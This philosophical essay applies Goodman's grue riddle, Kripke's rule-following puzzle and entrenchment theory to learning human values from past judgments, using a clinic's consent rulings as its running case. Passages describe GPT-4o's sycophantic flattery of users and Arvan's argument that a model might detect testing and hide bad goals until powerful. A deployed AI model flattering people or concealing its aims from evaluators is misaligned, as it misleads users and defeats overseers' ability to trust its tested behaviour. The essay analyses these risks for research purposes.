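# Projectible and gerrymandered generalizations in learning human values from past judgments

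## Learning values from past judgments

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people care about from their choices and judgments, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. It is appealing because people are better at judging cases than at stating principles. Most adults can tell that a particular remark at a funeral was cruel, even though hardly anyone could write a rule that picks out all cruel remarks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article about the human side of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want), describes the plan in its plainest form. Researchers ask people many questions about whether some action or outcome is better or worse, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to do well according to that model. One version of the plan, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a standard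 step in building chatbots.

A *verdict* here is a recorded human judgment that approves or disapproves of a particular act or outcome. A *learner* is any system that infers a rule from past verdicts and applies it to new cases. Many rules fit the same verdicts but give different results for novel cases, which differ from every judged case in some respect that may matter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem with his invented colour word "grue".

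### From verdicts to scores

Some verdicts are labelled cases, such as a request marked "approved" or "refused". Others are comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options for the same situation. Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Their running example is a user who asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the learner gets only that preference from the exchange.

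The learner's job is to find a scoring function r that makes such preferences unsurprising. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a situation x and two options y₁ and y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In this model, the chance that people pick an option depends only on how far its score leads the other's. If the scores are equal, each option is picked half the time. An option that leads by 1 is picked about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal the gap between scores but not their absolute level. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitted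 model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an amount of utility.

Fitting r means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a language model, engineers commonly take a network that has already learned to predict text and replace its last layer with a "head" that outputs one number. The network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numerical features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the simplest kind of head computes a weighted sum of these features, using learned weights. Because any text produces such a list, the fitted function will also score responses that no person has judged. Developers then train the chatbot toward high-scoring responses. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, since the chatbot may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the scores.

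### Four targets

What is the score a score of? The cautious answer in *From Approximation to Emergence* is that it represents whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, on the kind of responses they looked at. People usually hope for more than that. At least four targets hide behind the phrase "what people value":

- *recorded approval*: what people did approve;
- *approval if asked*: what they would approve if someone put the new case to them in the way the old cases came to them;
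- *reflective approval*: what they would approve after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over;
- *goodness*: what is in fact good or right, whether or not anybody would come to approve of it.

The four targets agree on easy cases. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's staff to send her scans to her new surgeon. The staff have approved many such requests, they would approve this one, reflection would not change their minds, and sending the scans is right. A learner trained on easy cases therefore gets the same data whichever target its designers had in mind.

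People have only judged cases that have come up, so a record of their approval doesn't cover new ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should align with, makes this point about preferences that researchers infer from behaviour. Such preferences are informative about choices people actually face, but much less so about rare situations such as emergencies, which may matter a great deal morally. A developer can ask people what they would say about an emergency, but their answer only adds one more case to the record and doesn't settle the next case nobody has asked about.

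People's immediate approval can conflict with considered judgment, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to weaken the signal that had limited flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The later judgment was also the company's, and users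 might have reached a different one.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) think the gap between what people say they want from AI and what they reward is systematic. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but when they judge an actual answer, they reward agreement more consistently than correction.

Reflective approval is hard to define, though it looks like the natural repair. The essay *Abstract approval-direction* proposes an agent that picks the action its operator would rate highest "upon reflection", and concedes that a formal version needs a definition of that phrase. One candidate, from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, is the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and the article doubts that it is well defined for real people. *Constructive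 Alignment* (2026) instead considers how far a person still supports the way things went, judging by the preferences they end up with. The two standards could diverge, because someone whom an assistant has slowly talked into wanting less may be content looking back, even if they would have rejected the change on full reflection.

That possibility is also a reason to distinguish reflective approval from goodness. People in hard circumstances learn to want less, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes, following the economist Amartya Sen, and fully informed people can still have cruel aims. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly objects that a system trained to maximize raters' approval aligns with the rating procedure, which may or may not be just. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* counters that philosophers dispute whether goodness in this sense exists, and that it "is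 not yet available as a target for AI training". That seems right in practice, since the data are human judgments whatever the goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a sensible response, which is to treat preferences as evidence of the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them, rather than as the target.

Researchers often leave the target unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, and because they drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works on alignment, most of them about learning from human preferences, which must have raised the 82%. Still,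 leaving the target unstated is clearly common, and it makes success on recorded approval easy to mistake for success on the other three targets.

### The clinic and its three rules

Imagine a clinic whose assistant learns from 1,000 past rulings on when the staff may release a patient's records. The last ruling dates from December 2026. In some of them the patient had freely agreed to the release and a signed form was on file, and the staff released the records. In the others there was neither agreement nor form, and they refused. Agreement and form never came apart. Consider three rules:

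- Rule A: release if the patient freely agreed.
- Rule S: release if a signed form is on file.
- Rule G: for requests that the clinic decides before 2027, release if the patient freely agreed; for later requests, release if a signed form is on file.

All three fit all 1,000 rulings. Early in 2027, a form arrives with a real signature, but the patient signed it under sedation and was in no state to agree. Under A the assistant refuses to release the records, while under S and G it releases them.

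The scoring machinery does not help here, and a little arithmetic shows why. Treat each ruling as a comparison between releasing and refusing, and let the score gap in favour of release be −3, plus one weight if the patient freely agreed, plus another weight if there is a signed form. Suppose training ends with weights that add up to 6. The model then gives these probabilities of release:

| Weight on agreement | Weight on form | Both present | Both absent | Form signed under sedation |
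|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The three rows fit the record equally well because only the sum of the weights affects the fit, and ten thousand more rulings of the same kind would not change that. Something other than the verdicts has to determine how the weight is split, perhaps the starting point of training or a built-in preference for small weights. This would be different if each verdict came with its reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the missing reasons as a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training, because the label records which option won but not which feature decided it. The learner has to infer the reason from patterns across many cases, and the clinic's files contain no such pattern.

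Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, confirm that the effects of two perfectly correlated features can't be separated, but add that perfect correlation is unrealistic in practice. Their experiment suggests that imperfect correlation is enough to cause problems. They took a dataset of chatbot responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined a "true" reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They used that reward to generate verdicts, then trained Bradley–Terry models on sets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees.

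As the correlation between the two qualities in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% (chance is 50%). The correlation explains only part of this weakness, because models trained without it still did almost five points worse on the conflicting examples. But a developer who tested only on examples with the training correlation would have noticed little of this drop. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so people in practice work near the middle of the range tested.

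### A proxy rule and a gerrymandered one

S and G give the same wrong answer about the sedated patient, but for different reasons.

S is a *proxy rule*, meaning that it relies on an ordinary feature that accompanied the valued one in the record but is not what people cared about. Signed forms have much in common, and an archivist might have good reason to sort by them. The forum post *Value generalisation 2* gives a familiar example from image recognition, in which the ordinary feature is snow. A classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies instead tells snowy backgrounds from bare ones, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

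G is *gerrymandered*. It fits the record but groups cases that have no relevant feature in common and are linked only by the wording of the rule. The releases it permits in 2026 all have the patient's agreement, while those it permits in 2027 all have a piece of paper.

S and G differ in what evidence could expose them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend designing data collection so that features that usually occur together are observed separately. Suppose the clinic had done this in 2026 by asking its staff to judge a request with a form signed under sedation, and they had refused it. That verdict would have eliminated S but not G, which agrees with A on every request the clinic decides before 2027, however unusual. Better data collection can therefore eliminate proxy rules like S, if someone thinks to test them, but no verdict from before 2027 can count against G without counting equally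 against A.

We also cannot dismiss G just because it mentions a date. If a new law had made a signed form sufficient from 1 January 2027, G would accurately summarize the clinic's legal duties, and A would be out of date. G looks absurd because we know, from outside the 1,000 rulings, that nothing relevant to a patient's consent changes at New Year.

A learner can check an ordinary prediction against what later happens. *Value generalisation 2* argues that values have no such ground truth. This is a little too strong, since the clinic can ask its staff about the sedated patient and learn what they would approve if asked, although asking comes too late if the assistant has already sent the records. The claim holds better for reflective approval and for goodness, which no one can check afterwards.

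What justifies choosing A when S and G fit all the past cases equally well? And why do good statistics on those cases not settle the choice, even when they include a perfect score on rulings held back for testing and stated probabilities that match observed frequencies?

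## Grue and why past judgments fit many rules

The clinic's Rule G has the same build as a colour word that Nelson Goodman made famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman wanted to know which past regularities we may expect to continue. Fix a future moment t, say the start of 2036. "Grue" then has this definition:

x is grue if and only if (someone examines x before t, and x is green) or (nobody examines x before t, and x is blue).

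An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller examines in 2026 and that stays green forever is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that stays in the rock until 2040.

Suppose jewellers have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares two arguments. The first starts with "Emerald 1 is green, Emerald 2 is green", and so on up to 1,000, and concludes that all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. Its premises are all true, because each of these emeralds is green and was examined before 2036. Both arguments generalize from 1,000 instances with no counterexamples, but their conclusions conflict for any emerald that nobody examines before 2036, which should be green according to the first and blue according to the second. So the form of the first argument can't be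 what makes it good. According to Speaks, we must either give up on induction or find a relevant difference between the two predicates.

The date looks like that difference, and we might try to ban predicates whose definitions mention a time. Goodman's answer was a second invented word, "bleen", which swaps the colours:

| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines them before t | grue | bleen |
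| Nobody examines them before t | bleen | grue |

We can also read the table in reverse and define "green" with the two invented words. Green things are then the grue things that someone examines before t, together with the bleen things that nobody examines by then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore need a date to define "green", so the ban excludes whichever words the speaker did not start with. A stricter ban, on every word that could be defined with a date, would leave no predicates.

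The same trick works on the clinic's rules if we define two new terms. A request has "agreeform" if the clinic decides it before 2027 and the patient freely agreed, or decides it later and a signed form is on file. A request has "formagree" if the clinic decides it before 2027 and a signed form is on file, or decides it later and the patient freely agreed. Rule G then becomes "release if the request has agreeform", which mentions no date. Rule A, which goes by the patient's agreement, becomes "before 2027, release if the request has agreeform; afterwards, release if it has formagree".

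Hiding the dates from the learner would stop G, but it would not stop a rule that lists last year's patients by name, goes by agreement for them and goes by the form for everyone else. If the designer hid the names too, someone could still write a similar rule using the ordinary features of each case.

### Counting the rules that fit

The clinic's two features, agreement and form, allow four kinds of case, and the 1,000 rulings cover two of them (both present, neither present). Four rules based only on these features fit the rulings: go by agreement, go by the form, require both, or accept either. For the patient who signed under sedation, two of these rules lead to release and two lead to refusal.

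Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A rule assigns "approve" or "disapprove" to each case, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Suppose people judge 1,000 distinct cases without a mistake. A rule that fits all these verdicts can still assign either verdict to each of the other 24 cases, which leaves 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules.

For any one of the 24 unjudged cases, the surviving rules form pairs that differ only on that case, so exactly half of them, 8,388,608, approve it. Once people judge that case, half the rules are eliminated, and the rest split evenly on each of the 23 remaining cases. After 1,023 verdicts, two rules are left, and they differ on the last case.

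Most records cover a far smaller share of the possible cases than this. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible cases, so verdicts on 1,000 different cases would leave 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules that fit. Repeated verdicts on the same kinds of case, like most of the clinic's, eliminate no more rules.

A learner that started by giving every rule the same probability would never learn anything about the next case, even though the record would raise the probability of each surviving rule from 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ to 1 in 2²⁴. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober gives a similar example in *No Model, No Inference*. An urn is filled with 1,000 balls, drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green. We then draw 250 balls from the urn without putting them back, and all are green. It is now more probable than before that every ball in the urn was green, but the chance that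 the next ball is green is still one half. (In Sober's version each ball is put back, which raises the chance somewhat because the same ball can be drawn again.) Evidence can therefore support a generalization without supporting any prediction about the next instance.

### Equal fit leaves the odds unchanged

Few people would give every rule the same probability, of course. Bayes' rule describes how the record should change whatever probabilities a learner starts with. For Rules A and G:

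P(A | record) / P(G | record) = [P(record | A) / P(record | G)] × [P(A) / P(G)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two rules fit the record. If both fit perfectly, the record has probability 1 under each, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose the learner starts by giving A a probability of 1%, G a probability of 0.001%, and all the rules that fit the record, including these two, a combined 2%. Once the record has eliminated the rules that don't fit, A rises to 50% and G to 0.05%, so A is still 1,000 times more probable than G. A million more rulings of the same kind would not change that ratio. Clerical errors would not change it either, as long as they are equally common under both rules, because A and G would still give each recorded ruling the same probability.

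Any preference for A must therefore come from outside the record. Sober reaches this result for the emeralds and then asks what could justify the starting odds. He distrusts odds assigned before all experience, and he doesn't count a report of personal confidence as evidence. That leaves a substantive theory to justify the odds. We expect emeralds to match in colour because we think they share a physical structure that determines colour. For the clinic, the theory might be that agreement matters because it gives patients control over who knows about their illnesses, and that New Year has no bearing on this. Sober acknowledges that such a theory already contains assumptions about the future.

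Neth's *Random Emeralds* tries to derive the low starting probability of "grue" from weaker assumptions. Suppose we sample emeralds at random, and an emerald's colour tells us nothing about when we will come across it. Then every order of a given mix of green and blue stones is equally probable. "All emeralds are grue" allows only one of those orders, with all the green stones before the blue ones. If we will see ten emeralds and the switch comes after the fifth, there are 252 possible orders of five green and five blue stones, so the grue hypothesis can't have a starting probability above 1/252. With fifty emeralds and the same switching point, the maximum is 1 in 2,118,760. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because fifty green stones can come in only one order.

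A small example shows how this works with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are four emeralds, and the number of green ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The probability that all are green starts at 1/5. If the switch comes after the second stone, all-grue means two green stones followed by two blue. That is one of six equally likely orders for two green and two blue stones, so its probability starts at 1/30. After two green stones, all-green has risen to 3/5 and all-grue to 1/10. The odds in favor of all-green are six to one both before and after the observations.

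This helps against G if requests reach the clinic in an order that has nothing to do with what makes a release right, but it doesn't help against S, the rule based on the signed form, because S does not depend on order. It also requires random sampling. In Neth's example, a shady broker shows you emeralds and also sells bets on the colour of the next one, so you have no good reason to expect green. Records of verdicts are rarely random samples of the cases to come, and a novel case is often novel because the process that produced the record was unlikely to include it.

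### Jackson's condition

Frank Jackson argued in "Grue" (1975) that nothing is wrong with the predicate "grue" itself. On this view, every predicate is projectible in the right circumstances, which depend on whether the sampled items would still have had the property if nobody had sampled them. Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, quotes the general version. The fact that certain Fs that are H are all G does not support the claim that Fs that are not H are G, if we know that the Fs in the first group would not have been G without being H. For instance, polished diamonds glint in the light, but they would not have glinted unpolished, so their glinting is no evidence of how unpolished diamonds look.

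For emeralds, let H be "someone has examined it". A green emerald in a jeweller's tray would have been green even if nobody had examined it. It would not have been grue, because an unexamined green thing is bleen. We may therefore project "green", but not "grue", to unexamined emeralds.

The same test can favour a grue-like predicate when the facts are different. Schramm imagines a factory accident in 2010 that produces moss-green paint that will turn sky blue in 2020. Anyone who knows the chemistry should expect a fence painted with it to be green in 2019 and blue in 2021.

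Sampling can also create the property we want to project. In *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo 'grue'*, Arruda (2022) reports an example from Jackson in which examining an elementary particle affects some of its properties, so it would be absurd to attribute these to particles nobody has examined. The same can happen when requests are reviewed. Suppose the clinic's reviewers telephone each patient before ruling, and some patients who signed without reading the form agree only because of the call. Among reviewed requests, a signed form then always goes with real agreement, but this does not justify an assistant in treating forms as proof of agreement in requests that nobody reviews.

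Jackson's condition also bears on what a learner can project. "The staff approved this release" fails the condition, because without a review there would have been no ruling. "The staff would approve it if asked" can pass if reviewing doesn't change the staff's standards, as it might if a supervisor reads the rulings. "The release is right" can also pass if its being right doesn't depend on the review. A learner trained on recorded approval has to project something else, and its designers can at least use the condition to work out what to check.

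The sedated patient is a harder test. All the earlier releases had the patient's agreement and hers doesn't, so let H be agreement. The earlier releases surely would not have been right if those patients had not agreed, so the signed forms in the record don't support releasing her files. This conclusion is correct, and the reasoning seems correct too, but it relies on knowing that agreement made the earlier releases right, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. Someone who accepted S would say that those releases would have been just as right without agreement. We know from physics and chemistry that looking at an emerald doesn't colour it, but the 1,000 rulings contain no comparable information about consent.

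Critics have raised a similar complaint about the emeralds themselves. A believer in grue can assert mirror-image claims, such as that this green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes two versions of the complaint. If the believer means "would have been" as we do, the claim is factual, and it conflicts with our whole theory of nature. A more radical believer might accept all the physical facts but disagree with us about which possible situations resemble ours. Warren thinks this person has changed the meaning of "would" and will make false predictions in practice. After t, they will deduce that a newly found emerald is blue, then look at it and see that it is green.

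Both replies are convincing for stones. For values, the first requires a background theory of what matters, and people agree much less about that than about mineralogy. The second requires a way to check. The clinic can find out what its staff would approve by asking them, but it has no comparable way to check what they would approve on reflection or what is good.

Arruda notes that Jackson conceded that the condition leaves open how we justify the background knowledge it uses, which is Hume's problem of why the past is any guide to the future. Schramm objects instead that Jackson never explains why knowing these counterfactuals should matter, and suggests that they are part of the evidence. Someone who accepts that an emerald is green, and not merely green while observed, already accepts that it would have been green unobserved. If this is right, a clerk who writes "released because she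 agreed" has recorded more evidence than one who writes "released", since only the first entry implies what the clerk would have done without the agreement.

### Kripke's puzzle and Arvan's impossibility argument

Goodman's riddle is about what to expect of emeralds. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another.

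In Kripke's example, you have never added numbers as large as 57. You work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The answer faithful to your past usage would then be 5. All your earlier sums fit both rules. Saying that you meant a procedure, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't rule out quus, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The sceptic concludes that no fact about your past behaviour or your mind makes it true that you meant plus.

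Goodman's riddle leaves open which rule to infer from the clinic staff's rulings. Kripke's puzzle is more unsettling because it leaves open whether the staff had a rule that covered the sedated patient before anyone thought of her.

Warren replies that we mean addition because we carry out the addition procedure, and that it makes no difference how a sceptic redescribes it. Kripke had objected to replies of this kind on the grounds that people make mistakes, so what they do can't by itself determine what they meant. This objection has less force for a machine if we only want to know what it will do. A trained network's weights determine its output, or at least the probability of each output, for every input, including those nobody has tested. The difficulty is finding out how it would respond.

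Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks this difficulty is insurmountable. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which Arvan wrote in January 2025 to summarize a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that reliable alignment of large language models is provably impossible. The argument has the shape of both puzzles:

1. A language model can meet endlessly many prompts and situations, so there is no end to the functions it might have learned.
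2. To make sure that its behaviour fits human values, researchers need to know how it will behave across all these situations.
3. Their evidence covers a tiny part of them. This holds for behavioural tests and for studies of a model's inner workings alike, and no safety test has ever involved a model with real power over humanity.
4. For any well-behaved function that fits the evidence, there are badly behaved ones that fit it equally well. Arvan contrasts "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until gaining power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie from then on.
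5. Therefore no research can show which function a model has learned until it misbehaves.
6. Therefore reliable alignment is impossible, and we can only do with AI what we do with people, which is to rely on police, armies and social incentives.

The date in the fourth step has passed without any such seizure of power, but the argument works equally well with a later date. The first step is a little exaggerated, since there are only finitely many prompts of limited length in a limited vocabulary. This hardly matters, because ten features are enough to leave 16.8 million rules that fit the past judgments.

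The third step is more doubtful than it looks, because evidence about infinitely many inputs need not come one input at a time. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that doubles whole numbers gives an even output for every one of its infinitely many possible inputs. Nobody has anything like such a proof for the honesty of a language model, and it isn't clear how one would state the theorem. The example therefore shows a gap in the claim of impossibility but offers little practical reassurance.

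The main problem is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. If two functions fit the evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't change their relative odds, so the odds are even only if they were even before. If there are infinitely many functions, they can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. If there are finitely many, equal probabilities are possible, but they produce the learner that is stuck at 50% on every new case. Actual learners do better, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models did on new examples.

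Suppose someone is 99% sure that equal shares correctly describes a learner, and gives the remaining 1% to the view that the learner will handle new cases correctly. The learner then gets 20 new cases right. Under equal shares, the chance of this was 1 in 1,048,576, so the odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of equal shares to more than 10,000 to 1 against. The 20 successes don't rule out a function that starts giving wrong answers at some later date, since it predicts the same successes. But how much weight that function deserves depends on its starting probability, which we can't raise by pointing out that there is one such function for every date.

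Arvan also gives a causal reason for worry, which doesn't depend on the number of functions. The Scientific American article says that language models learn to reason strategically and can detect when they are being tested, and that a system with bad goals would do best to hide them until it is strong enough. This makes "honest until powerful" much more credible than "honest until some arbitrary date". If a model told the truth because it was being tested, it would not have done so otherwise, so by Jackson's condition its record in tests doesn't support predictions about its conduct outside them. Researchers can investigate whether this is so for a given model, for instance by varying the signs that a test is under way. The worry is serious, but experiments have to settle whether it applies, and it may apply to some models more than others.

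The argument also proves too much, because it applies to a child who has told the truth for fifteen years as well as to a language model. The child will meet endlessly many situations, and the parents have seen only a few, none of which involved real power. The child's record fits the rule "tell the truth until my thirtieth birthday" as well as it fits honesty. If the argument works, no parent can ever have good reason to trust a grown son or daughter, and no one can have good reason to expect bread to nourish or bridges to hold.

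Arvan might accept the comparison with people, since the article ends by recommending for AI the same controls we use on one another. But the case for those controls is also inductive. Police and social pressure have deterred wrongdoing so far, which fits both "punishment deters" and "punishment deters until 2036". If we may dismiss the second rule as gerrymandered, we need a reason why we may never dismiss a rule about a language model that includes a similar date.

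We trust the child partly because we know a great deal about how people develop, from our own case and countless others, and this knowledge makes a sudden change at thirty improbable before we look at the particular child. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new kind of AI system, so the starting odds we bring to its record are less well founded, and the record can't correct that.

The impossibility argument still shows that a learner needs an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. Every learner that predicts anything has one. In the ten-feature example, a learner might assume that either a single feature decides every verdict or the verdict is always the same. Only 22 rules meet this assumption: two for each feature (approve when it is present, or approve when it is absent), plus "always approve" and "never approve".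 Five well-chosen verdicts are then enough to identify the right rule, whereas a learner with no assumption needs all 1,024.

The learner's choice of rule depends almost entirely on this assumption, which may be false. If two features matter together, as when a release needs both the patient's agreement and a doctor's signature, the learner may settle on a wrong rule after five verdicts and apply it with complete confidence. Its designers therefore need some reason to think that its bias suits the values in question. One familiar candidate is a preference for simple rules. Goodman proposed entrenchment, which favours predicates that people have often projected before.

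## Entrenchment as a test of which rule to extend

To answer the riddle, Goodman turned from the emeralds to what people have done with words. People have used "green" countless times to predict the colour of things they hadn't seen yet, and nobody has seriously used "grue" that way. Goodman called this history *entrenchment*. A predicate's entrenchment depends on how often people have used it, or another predicate with the same extension, in past projections. (The extension of a predicate is the class of things it applies to.)

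"Green" is more entrenched than "grue" only because people have actually used it. Predictions with "grue" would have been just as correct so far, so a better record of success can't explain the difference.

Entrenchment belongs to the class a word refers to, not to the word itself, so French speakers who predict with "vert" add to the entrenchment of "green", and a newly coined synonym is already as entrenched as "green". Being familiar isn't enough to make a word entrenched. Everyone knows the word "unicorn", but hardly anyone has used it to generalize from observed cases to new ones.

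### How one hypothesis overrides another

Goodman's theory deals with hypotheses of the form "All P are Q". A hypothesis is *supported* if people have found at least one P that is Q, *violated* if they have found a P that is not, and *exhausted* if they have checked every P. "Every release in March 2026 had the patient's agreement" is exhausted once someone has read the whole March file, because nothing is left to predict. Goodman compares only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

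Two such hypotheses conflict if they give incompatible results for some case that is still open. One of them overrides the other if it is better entrenched and does not itself conflict with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. There are then three possible outcomes for a hypothesis:

- *projectible*: every hypothesis that conflicts with it has lost to a better entrenched one;
- *unprojectible*: a conflicting hypothesis overrides it;
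- *nonprojectible*: it conflicts with another hypothesis, and nothing overrides either of them.

"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" share the word "emeralds", so we only need to compare "green" with "grue". "Green" is much better entrenched, so the green hypothesis is projectible and the grue hypothesis is unprojectible.

Goodman's original theory of entrenchment had several separate rules. Howard Kahane offered counterexamples to it in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* in 1965. The single rule given here comes from a revision that Goodman published with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler in 1970.

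### The clinic's three rules

All three of the clinic's rules qualify for the competition. The 1,000 rulings support Rule A (go by the patient's free agreement), Rule S (go by the signed form) and Rule G (go by agreement before 2027 and by the form afterwards). No ruling violates any of them, and more requests are still to come. The rules share the same outcomes, "release" and "refuse", so only the features they rely on can differ in entrenchment.

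Rule G relies on the feature we earlier named "agreeform". Nobody has ever projected that predicate or any other with the same extension. Goodman's test depends on which predicates people have projected, so defining "agreement" in terms of "agreeform" wouldn't help G.

What happens next depends on how agreement compares with signed forms. If these three rules are the only candidates, the outcomes are:

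| Which feature is better entrenched | Rule A | Rule S | Rule G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, clearly | projectible | unprojectible | unprojectible |
| Neither, clearly | nonprojectible | nonprojectible | unprojectible |
| Signed forms, clearly | unprojectible | projectible | projectible |

The last entry follows from the rule, though it looks like a mistake. G survives because A can't override it if S defeats A, and because G no longer conflicts with S. The clinic will decide every remaining request after New Year, when G and S give the same results, so G is now only another way of stating S.

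The middle row seems the most realistic. People have reasoned from free agreement in medicine, trade, sex and sport for as long as there have been records. But clerks also routinely reason from signed forms, and in a records office they probably do so more often than they ask what a patient really wanted. Nobody has counted either kind of projection, and it isn't obvious how to. So A overrides G, but neither A nor S overrides the other.

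That is a gain, since the rulings alone couldn't separate A from G. But it doesn't help with the patient who signed under sedation, because the theory gives no basis for choosing between S and A. A learner that followed Goodman strictly would make no prediction about her, so it would at least have a reason to ask someone.

### Bags of marbles

Goodman allows a predicate to inherit entrenchment from more general ones. Without this, entrenchment would be a very conservative test. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) retells his example of a stack of bags of marbles. We empty several bags and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we confidently expect the rest to be black too, although a single marble would normally be weak evidence about the others in its bag.

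Our confidence comes from an *overhypothesis*, "Each bag in this stack is uniform in colour", which implies that one marble is enough to find out the colour of the new bag. In Goodman's terms, "bag in this stack" is a parent of "marble in the new bag", because it applies to whole bagfuls, including the class of marbles in the new bag. "Uniform in colour" is similarly a parent of "black". A predicate that nobody has projected before can inherit entrenchment from a well-entrenched parent.

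Kemp and colleagues turned this into a statistical model with several levels. The bottom level is the marbles we have drawn, and the next is the share of each colour in each bag. The top level describes the whole stack with two quantities, α and β. Here β is the average share of black marbles across bags, and α describes how mixed the individual bags are. When α is small, most bags are nearly all one colour. The learner uses the draws to infer the bags' colour shares together with α and β.

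If α and β are known, and we have drawn n marbles from a bag and found k of them black, the model gives:

P(next marble is black) = (k + αβ) / (n + α)

In effect, the learner adds α imaginary marbles, in the average mix of colours, to the ones actually drawn. Suppose half of all marbles are black and we have drawn one black marble from a new bag. If α is 0.1, that draw raises the probability that the next marble is black from 50% to 1.05/1.1, about 95%. If α is 10, the probability rises only to 6/11, about 55%.

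A 1983 psychology experiment asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that nearly all of the tribe had brown skin, but they didn't conclude that most were obese. The model was given a version of the same puzzle, after data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes in which skin colour was uniform within each tribe and obesity varied. From one member of a new tribe, it predicted that the share with brown skin was 0.99, but it needed many more obese examples to predict that most of the tribe was obese. A comparison model with α and β fixed in advance gave 0.75 for both traits, because it couldn't use the data on earlier tribes to make predictions about a new one.

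An overhypothesis can also cover feature values the learner has never seen. After seeing some bags of all black marbles and others of all white marbles, a learner might believe that every bag is uniform in color, or only that every bag is all black or all white. Both beliefs fit the evidence, but Kemp and colleagues point out that they differ when a green marble is drawn from a new bag. The first implies that the rest of the bag is green, while the second gives no guidance.

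### Learning a new domain from one ruling

The same idea works for verdicts. Suppose a hospital's staff rule on requests in 18 areas, such as adult surgery, children's surgery and photographs for teaching. In each area, they have ruled on some requests where people's agreement and the paperwork supported different verdicts. Someone's agreement decided the matter in all 18 areas, but whose agreement counted varied. For adults it was the patient's, and for small children it was the parent's.

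The hospital now starts handling requests for teenagers' counselling notes. The learner considers four rules, which base release on the teenager's agreement, the parent's agreement, a signed form, or an official stamp. The first request has a form and a stamp. The teenager agrees to the release, but the parent objects. The staff release the notes.

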